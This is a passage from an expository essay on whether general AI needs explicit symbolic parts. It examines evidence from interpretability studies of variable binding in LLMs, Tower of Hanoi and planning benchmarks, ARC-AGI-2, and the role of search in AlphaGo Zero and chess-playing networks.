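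The network's answer fits the examples as well as the human one does, so it is not a logical mistake. But the network has learned about each digit separately, whereas a person learns something about numbers in general. Marcus thought that a mind needs machinery for variables from the start, and that experience alone would not supply it. In 1999 he and his colleagues played made-up "sentences" to seven-month-old infants. Some followed an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and paid more attention when these broke the pattern they were used to. Marcus took this as evidence that the infants had learned a rule with variables, because familiarity with particular syllables could not explain the difference.

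### How a list of numbers can record who loves whom

A neural network represents everything as a list of numbers, called a vector. Suppose that John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3). Adding their vectors, the obvious way to represent a thought about both, gives (3, 4) in either order, so the sum doesn't record who loves whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each person to a role.

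The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution in 1990. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the idea, which is to give the roles vectors too. Let the lover's role be (1, 1) and the loved one's role be (1, −1). To bind a person to a role, multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers:

- John as lover: (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)
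- Mary as loved one: (1×1, 1×−1, 3×1, 3×−1) = (1, −1, 3, −3)

Their sum, (3, 1, 4, −2), represents "John loves Mary". The same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts are now distinct. (The verb would need a role of its own, which this example leaves out.)

The network can also recover each person's vector. It finds the lover in (3, 1, 4, −2) by adding the first two numbers and halving the result, then doing the same with the last two. This gives (2, 1), which is John. Subtracting instead of adding gives the loved one, (1, 3), which is Mary. In the other sentence, the same steps return Mary as the lover and John as the loved one. They would work for anyone else, including a person whose vector had never been in that role before. The lover's role therefore works as a variable, although the network only multiplies and adds.

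Recovery is exact as long as no role's vector is a combination of the others, and longer vectors allow for many roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that a network like this merely implements a symbol system. That may be a serious point for a theory of the mind, but they would be conceding that a neural network can have what premise 1 requires.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, 2025) goes further for the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. It introduces a symbolic language, PSL, whose programs can be turned into a kind of transformer, and proves that PSL is universal, meaning it can in principle express any computation. The proof shows what such networks can compute, but whether they learn to do so through training is an empirical question.

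### Looking for variables inside LLMs

The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported an encouraging result in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a small network on a long series of made-up miniature languages. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising them was useless and the network had to learn to combine words it had only just been given. On new languages, it performed nearly as well as people and made some of the same mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, think such training improves systematicity even in small networks. However, the experiment measured only the network's answers, and a network could answer correctly without containing anything like a variable.

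*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of large language models. It uses the patterns from the infant experiment, with random fragments of text in place of syllables. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by an unfinished "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the right continuation is "ks". For an ABB pattern, it would be "ixe". Because the fragments are random, knowing which ones usually appear together doesn't help. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples.

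Transformers contain many small components called attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that mattered, working in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last fragment of each example with the two before it and register whether it is an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict whether an A or a B should come next.
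- Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up the fragment that fills that role in the unfinished example.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same fragment appeared at the same place, but as an A in one prompt and a B in the other. They then copied the output of particular heads from one run into the other. The model's answer shifted towards the one that the other pattern required, which would not have happened if those heads had carried only the identity of the fragment. As they switched off these heads, the probability the model gave to the right answer fell quickly to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had this effect only after nearly all the heads in the model were off.

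They tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models, which are older and mostly smaller, did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The larger models went through the same three stages when they solved letter-string and word analogies, but they used partly different heads for the word analogies. The models therefore seem to have several similar mechanisms for applying rules rather than a single general-purpose one.

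The variables were not perfectly abstract either, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads also contained traces of the particular fragments. Still, a simple decoder trained on those outputs for one set of fragments could tell ABA from ABB for a completely different set more than 98% of the time, so the outputs did contain an abstract signal. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models carry out symbolic operations or only approximate them. Their tasks are also very short. A three-item pattern is a clean test for a variable, but a long calculation would need many variables and steps.

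McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's kind of binding in a wider range of material. They fitted an equation of the form used for John and Mary to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still gave the same answers. It mostly did, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven LLMs. In one of the LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the method worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and English. They could also edit the vectors to change how a network interpreted a sentence. After a network had processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network behaved as if the doctor had helped the clever lawyer.

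The equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when it was fitted without any such sentences. This suggests that the network combines words and roles in a regular way, rather than storing a separate code for every word in every position. However, Smolensky co-wrote the paper, so the theory's inventor helped to test it. An approximation that leaves behaviour largely unchanged may also miss whatever causes the remaining errors.

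Other evidence is weaker. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) ran 1,000 random programs through a transformer and found that its internal representations of the same variable clustered tightly, whatever the surrounding code. But the experimenters had first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable was being mentioned. Each variable was also a letter of the alphabet, so a network that recorded only which letter it had read might produce similar clusters.

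### Why some networks learn rules and others don't

LLMs learn from so much text that it is hard to say where their symbolic mechanisms come from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, which let them control everything the networks learned from. Webb also co-wrote the earlier study of LLMs.

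Researchers measured the average difference between a network's internal signals for ABA and ABB patterns, then added that difference to the signal in the middle of a new problem. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gave the opposite pattern's answer. A high rate means that the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens (the items that make it up) and uses the pattern to choose its answer.

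| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Different tokens | 0% with 50 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Different rules, using 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

The networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems with at least 95% accuracy, although their flip rate was only 5%. They had learned a statistical shortcut. Good answers to familiar kinds of problem are therefore poor evidence of symbol manipulation, as sceptics about LLMs have often said. With far more training, however, the networks' flip rate eventually rose sharply, so a network that starts with a shortcut does not always keep it.

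Li and Webb came close to testing systematicity directly. They trained networks on data in which each token only ever played one role, as if John were always the lover, and then swapped the roles. Networks trained with 100 different tokens failed, and those trained with 10,000 succeeded. Variety in the data made up for something that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought had to be built into a network's design.

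The network's design mattered surprisingly little. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that look useful for handling variables, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. They also tried a plain network with no attention heads, the type that Marcus had criticised. It reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train. This shows that a plain network can learn to treat a role separately from what fills it. It does not overturn Marcus's example of the even numbers, because Li and Webb's networks had seen every token in some role during training, whereas his network had never seen a 1 in the last place.

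Li and Webb's networks developed symbol abstraction heads, as LLMs do, but applied the rule to the new example by a different method. Nobody yet knows how the plain network applies the rule, or whether variety in the data has the same effect in a large model trained on ordinary text.

### Learned or built by hand

Yang and colleagues conclude that their work counts against Marcus's view that symbol-processing machinery must be there from the start, and supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that thought needs such machinery in some form. The evidence for the first conclusion is better, because finding variables inside a network that reasons well shows only how that network does it. Another system might do it differently, as Li and Webb's shortcut-takers did as long as the problems stayed familiar.

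Premise 1 is very hard to deny if it means only that a general AI must be able to apply a rule to new cases. Dreyfus's driver is a counterexample to the stronger reading, that all intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, and nobody has convincingly explained it away. Griffiths and colleagues take a position in between. They think symbolic systems are the right description of many problems that people and networks have to solve, but that the processes that solve them may only approximate such systems.

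Only the weaker reading is well established, and it gives developers no reason to build symbolic parts by hand. If networks reliably learn symbol manipulation on their own, premise 1 remains true, but premise 2 is false and premise 3 loses its support. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, cites the learned mechanisms as a motivation for neurosymbolic systems. They might support building such systems if an engineer could connect a solver to them, but they could equally be a reason to leave the solver out. The answer depends on how far the learned ability extends beyond three-item patterns.

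Researchers used Smolensky's work on binding and Marcus's patterns to decide what to look for inside LLMs, so knowledge of the classical debates has helped them understand these systems. But that knowledge was not needed to produce the mechanisms, which Llama-3.1 acquired in training without anyone at Meta designing them. In Li and Webb's experiments, more varied data produced more symbol manipulation, and a machine-learning engineer can supply such data without training in logic.

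## How reliably neural networks reason without symbolic parts

The symbolic mechanisms that researchers have found inside LLMs handle patterns of three items. Premise 2 is about longer reasoning, in which a network must apply rules hundreds of times in a row, often to cases larger than any in its training data. Puzzles are a convenient test of this because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules, and a short program can check every move.

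### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n discs of different sizes. The discs start in a stack on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

One method solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. The solver moves all but the largest disc to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, then moves the others on top of it. Moving "all but the largest" is the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the solver can repeat the method on smaller and smaller puzzles until only one disc is left. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands the method for three discs can in principle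 use it for ten, because the number of discs is a variable in the method, but a network that had only learned what solutions to small puzzles look like could not.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, made the Tower of Hanoi puzzle famous among AI researchers in June 2025. The team tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained further to reason at length before answering, on Hanoi and three other puzzles. Checker Jumping involves swapping two rows of checkers, and Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had no tools. The team took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text), and checked the moves in a simulator.

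The main comparison was between two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and their counterparts without extended reasoning. The plain versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

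The result most relevant to premise 2 came from a variation on the experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. This should have been much easier than finding the algorithm, but the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

### Objections to the Apple study

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, no more than five pairs can cross, yet the first version of Apple's paper tested larger groups and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in the comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus dismissed the comment as error-ridden and written as a joke. But the puzzles were impossible, and Apple's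 team removed them from a revised version. The team replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the 64,000-token limit allows for 12 or 13 discs at most, and some models' answers broke off with a remark that the full list would be too long. Apple's team dropped all sizes above 12 discs. But an eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. With eight discs, the first wrong move was typically around the 40th of 255, whereas a model that had only stopped short would have listed only correct moves.

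Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at about eight discs, so output length can explain only part of the problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble from four discs onwards and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

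On River Crossing, however, the same model did far better than Apple's results suggest. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves but can be done by repeating a simple routine. It also had little trouble with small groups in a boat for two, where Apple's models had mostly failed. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of crossings work and the model has to search for one.

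Lawsen's last objection was that the models had a correct method for solving the puzzle. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are well known and were probably in the training data. That is a fair reason not to credit the models with discovering the method. But the program takes the number of discs as a variable, so a model that writes it has the general rule in some form, and its failures on long lists of moves are failures to carry out that rule.

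### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of solving the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, is 0.99<sup>31</sup>, or 73%. That chance falls to 28% for seven discs, 8% for eight, and under 1% for nine. The model's accuracy on each move stays the same, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc, so on a graph the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

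Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell abruptly past a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, so models from late 2025 still showed the collapse. They took the abruptness as a sign of "brittle, heuristic reasoning", because genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But they also point out that a constant error rate produces a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. An abrupt drop therefore doesn't show whether a system has no grasp of the method or has the method and occasionally makes mistakes.

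*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers some evidence that models fail on long problems because small random errors add up. Models had to write out the first moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, with the discs numbered in random order so that a memorised answer wouldn't help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, following the curve that such errors would produce.

Some of Apple's observations don't fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs but before move 50 with 12. If its error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average, however many discs there were. Random slips also can't account for the failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, because a model with a 1% error rate per move would solve it about 90% of the time. Random slips explain failures well when a puzzle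 needs a very long list of easy moves, but not when each move takes some thought.

If the errors are occasional slips, repetition should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used repetition to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER makes a separate request to an LLM for each move and includes only the information needed for that move. It repeats the request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, and it discards responses with warning signs such as the wrong format.

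If each response is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer in competition with the right one, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of a perfect 20-disc solution is about 99%. Without voting, the same model would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves.

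Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small LLMs without extended reasoning were good enough for this. But people had decided in advance what counted as a step, and ordinary software passed on the state of the puzzle and counted the votes. Voting also works only where the right answer is the model's most likely one. If a model usually makes the same wrong move in some position, more votes make that move more certain to win. MAKER is good evidence that networks can carry out a very long procedure inside a suitable harness, but it doesn't show that they can find such a procedure.

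### Hanoi with a robot arm

Marcus thinks a study from Tufts University, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), vindicates Apple's paper. In the study, a simulated robot arm played Hanoi with numbered blocks instead of discs and three areas of a table instead of pegs. The researchers compared a neurosymbolic hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

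π0 was trained in two versions. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the moves, while the other received a correct plan one step at a time.

| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block Hanoi | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block Hanoi | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Marcus quotes the hybrid's figures and the best π0 figures correctly, but leaves out the π0 version that was given a correct plan. That version did not have to plan and still never finished a game. Duggan and colleagues attribute π0's failures mainly to handling, because the arm repeatedly missed the place where it was supposed to grasp or release a block.

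The scores for a single block are another reason to treat the gap between 95% and 34% as weak evidence about reasoning. Three-block Hanoi takes seven moves, and a robot that completes each move 87% of the time would complete all seven about 38% of the time, even with a perfect plan. The actual score was 34%. The calculation is rough because π0's failures clustered in the first few moves.

The four-block result is better evidence. By the same calculation, π0 should have finished about 12% of the 15-move games, but it finished none. Neither version had seen a four-block game in training, and both appeared to repeat the movements of the three-block game, carrying the first block to the right-hand area when it belonged in the middle. Premise 2 predicts this kind of error. The version with a plan made the error even though the instruction named the correct area.

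The hybrid trained on less data than π0 but had more help from people. Its 50 demonstrations showed only single-block moves, with no games of Hanoi, while π0 trained on 300 longer demonstrations. But people had labelled the hybrid's demonstrations and linked them to show which moves could follow which, which came close to giving it the legal moves. A solver worked out a formal description of the game from these links. An existing classical planner, MetricFF, then searched for a solution, and small neural networks moved the arm. Nobody wrote the rules of Hanoi by hand, but the designers had already divided the problem into objects, moves and positions, all of which π0 had to find in pixels. Marcus himself notes that the hybrid is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out what each new occasion requires.

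The network might have done poorly even with more data. The hybrid's method comes from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), in which the competing systems failed at Hanoi even after 500 demonstrations of the full game. The hybrid also trained in 34 minutes, against about 40 hours for π0, and used about one-eightieth of the energy.

Duggan and colleagues also asked three models that read both images and text to plan the game's moves from pictures of the start and the goal. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one otherwise. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. The researchers concluded that such models are unreliable planners, which is reasonable if a failure rate of about one in six is too high for a robot. However, the results also suggest that planning ability depends heavily on the network's size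 and training.

Other robotics results from 2026 are mixed. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) describes a purely neural controller whose success rate on a standard set of long tasks rose from 17.3% to 97.6% after reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets a reward for success. So a low score for a network trained only on demonstrations doesn't show the limit of what networks can do, although this result is weak evidence about tasks longer than those a robot has practised. In September 2026, *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues) still described VLAs as brittle on procedures with many dependent steps.

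In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a neural network picked out the relevant facts in simulated homes and a symbolic search planned the chores. This hybrid succeeded in 90% to 99.5% of tasks, far more often than networks working alone, which still did worse when they were larger or wrote out more reasoning. As at Tufts, the hybrid had a formal model of what each action does, while the networks had to infer it.

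### Planning tests

Planning researchers can compare networks with symbolic programs more directly by giving both the same formal problem. They write the problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), listing the objects, the starting position, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. In a delivery problem, for instance, the action "drive" requires a road between two cities and changes the truck's location.

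From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used planning problems to argue that LLMs can't plan. Their best-known test was Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks in a given order. They also used a disguised version that keeps the same structure but replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. The change doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of the words. LLMs of the time did badly on the ordinary version and worse on the disguised one, and some solved none of the disguised problems. This was strong evidence that the models relied on familiar wording. The problems were also small. In the group's PlanBench dataset, Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and no task needs more than 16 steps.

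By late 2025 the evidence had changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested LLMs and classical planners on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. They also tested a disguised version of the problems, with all names replaced by random strings. Each LLM had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners, which had 30 minutes per problem, included LAMA, the usual point of comparison in this research, and Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers have since updated their results with newer models.

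| System | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

The claim that LLMs can't plan was true of GPT-3.5 but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Disguising the wording of planning problems used to cause near-total failure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems in disguise than in plain wording. In its written reasoning, it identified four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, including Sokoban, which it recognized from the grid with objects to push. It never identified the other four kinds, yet it solved only seven fewer of those problems when they were disguised.

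Some of the plans ran to hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A fixed error rate of 1% per step would make plans this long very unlikely to succeed, so the slips that ruin long Hanoi solutions must be much rarer in some models or some kinds of problem. Gemini's written reasoning shows how it avoided the combinatorial explosion. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which takes more moves than necessary but hardly any search.

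Results varied widely between kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 at preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, where the actions are repetitive. It lost 16 to 31 at coordinating planetary rovers and 15 to 22 at Sokoban, where one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They are far cheaper to run, because they use one processor core and often finish in seconds, while an LLM needs a large cluster of specialised chips.

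### ARC-AGI-2

A planning problem states its rules in full. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, test whether a system can work out a rule for itself. In ARC-AGI-2 each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a hidden change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, built from simple ideas such as movement and counting, and most people can solve most of the puzzles. (The next version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games.)

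The design is difficult for both symbolic AI and neural networks, because programmers can't write the rules in advance and a handful of examples gives a network very little to learn from.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that Nicky Case and Nora Danger built to see how far symbolic methods could get. AlexNot looks for a short program that accounts for all the examples. It starts with rough candidates, keeps and varies the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to suggest what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. It did about as well as the top three entries in the 2025 ARC contest, which had to run on limited hardware, and was over 5,000 times cheaper. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, AlexNot scored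 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

Frontier LLMs had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The two figures come from different test sets, and the difference, if anything, favours AlexNot. Its makers could see the puzzles behind its figure, which are public, whereas the Foundation verifies frontier models on puzzles that it doesn't publish. But the LLMs had more resources, since they cost far more to run and were trained on an enormous amount of text.

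AlexNot is a good argument for symbolic search as a method that needs little compute and produces programs people can read. It doesn't show that general AI needs symbolic search, because neural networks did much better than AlexNot on a test designed to expose their weakness with new rules. Case and Danger don't claim that general AI needs it either. They favour hybrids and say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

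### Average accuracy and guaranteed correctness

Premise 2 holds that networks won't learn to manipulate symbols "reliably", which can mean either that they will make too many mistakes or that nothing guarantees they won't make any. On the first meaning, the premise has quickly become less plausible. Later models largely overcame the effect of disguised wording, and at least one solved the small River Crossing puzzles that the models Apple tested had failed. The weaknesses that persisted into 2026 are narrower. Networks still struggled with very long solutions without error correction, with puzzles that few sequences of moves can solve, and with controlling robots on tasks longer than those they had practised. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk too.

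Under the second meaning, the premise is still true of every LLM, and higher scores can't make it false. GPT-5 solved all 45 standard problems in which an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, but a system that fails 6% of the time would have about a one-in-sixteen chance of doing the same. GPT-5 solved 38 of the disguised versions of these problems.

A classical planner guarantees that any plan it returns is valid for the problem as described, but not that it will find one. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 of the 360 problems, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. When such a planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas an LLM that fails can return a list of actions that looks just like a valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues could discard the invalid plans only because they had a program to check them.

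For a railway signal or a drug dose, this difference may matter more than the average score. It matters less for the argument that general AI needs symbolic parts, because general AI only has to match people, who have no such guarantee either. Few people could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake, but they can notice an illegal move and go back to fix it, or use a pencil or a computer when a task is too long to do in their heads. A network that could do the same would meet the human standard without an internal symbolic part, though it might well need symbolic tools.

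## What search, solvers and proof checkers add to neural networks

Premise 3 is that developers must add explicit symbolic parts to neural networks. A direct way to test it is to measure how much worse systems with such parts perform without them. Board games, geometry and mathematical proof offer the best evidence, because researchers have published results for both the combined systems and some of their parts.

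### Ways of combining the two

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six types of combination:

1. A network takes in symbols, such as words, and produces symbols, with nothing symbolic in between. An ordinary LLM counts.
2. A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as AlphaGo's search does.
3. A network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a symbolic program, as in Mao's system for answering questions about pictures.
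4. A symbolic program produces examples, and developers train a network on them.
5. Developers build symbolic rules into the structure of a network.
6. A network contains a symbolic reasoner and calls on it when needed.

Kautz's types describe how the parts connect, but what a system would lose without its symbolic part depends more on what that part does. The symbolic part can play four main roles. It can generate the training signal, meaning the examples or rewards from which the network learns. It can search while the finished system works on a problem. It can check answers that the network proposes. It can also supply knowledge that people have written down, such as the theorems of geometry. Switching off the symbolic part of a finished system doesn't test the first role, because whatever the network learned from that part remains in its weights.

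### How AlphaGo Zero searches

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its network, which has two outputs. It gives each legal move a probability, P, of being the one to play, and it gives the position a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win).

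The program could simply play the move with the highest P. Instead it first explores the tree of possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that dates from 2006. For every move in the tree it stores P, the number of simulations that have passed through the move (N), and the average value of the positions they reached (Q). Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
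2. The network evaluates that position and assigns a P to each move available there.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds 1 to the N of each move, and updates each Q with the new value. What is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

The score in the first step is

Q + cP√(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network likes but the search has neglected, since it shrinks as N grows.

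Suppose that c is 1 and a position has two legal moves. Move A has a Q of 0.1, a P of 0.6 and 8 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.3, a P of 0.4 and 1 visit. There have been 9 visits in total, and the square root of 9 is 3, so the scores are

- A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3
- B: 0.3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.9

The program explores B, although the network initially rated A higher. If the new position is bad, with a value of −0.7, B's average drops to −0.2 and its score to about 0.22. A's score is now 0.31, so the next simulation returns to A. After all the simulations, the program normally plays the move it visited most.

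Search also produces the training signal. After each practice game, the program has two records for every position: the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π), and the eventual winner (z, which is 1 or −1). Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σπ log p

where v is the network's value for the position and p its probability for each move. (The full formula includes a small penalty for large weights.) The first term is large when the network misjudges who will win. The second gets smaller as the network's move probabilities approach the search's. Because the search usually picks better moves than the network's first impression, the network always has something better to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger.

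People gave the program the rules of Go, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game, but no strategy. They also supplied the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.

### Playing without search

Silver and colleagues rated the finished program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. With search and five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move with the highest P, scored 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. That figure is too extreme to take literally, but it suggests how much the search adds.

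Even so, the network alone was a strong player. It was rated only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search. But the network had learned from the results of search in 29 million practice games, so this comparison doesn't show how good a network would become if it were trained without search.

Human knowledge of Go contributed less. AlphaGo Master used the same learning and search methods as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and used hand-made features of the position. Its Elo rating was 4,858, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. This result illustrates Sutton's argument well, because the general method beat the same method with human insight added. However, AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, which are chases that can cross the whole board and that human beginners learn early. A person can explain a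 ladder in a sentence, as they can McCarthy's checkers stratagem.

The gain from search is smaller in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) held a tournament that included AlphaZero (DeepMind's later program for several games) and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program built on the same principles). Each played both with a search of 400 simulations per move and without search, using only its network's assessments of positions.

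| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |

(The Go and chess ratings are on separate scales, and the programs had different amounts of time to search.)

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a neural network could play chess without searching during a game. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer to predict the estimates. During a game, the network rates each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest rating.

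The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, and that people tend to resign lost games that a program would play out.

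Those lost games exposed a weakness in overwhelmingly strong positions, where the network rates many moves as equally good and keeps no record of the plan it was following. It sometimes switched from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. To fix this, the researchers had the player consult Stockfish, which uses search, when the network's five best moves all had more than a 99% chance of winning. The player described as "searchless" therefore used some search in its easiest positions.

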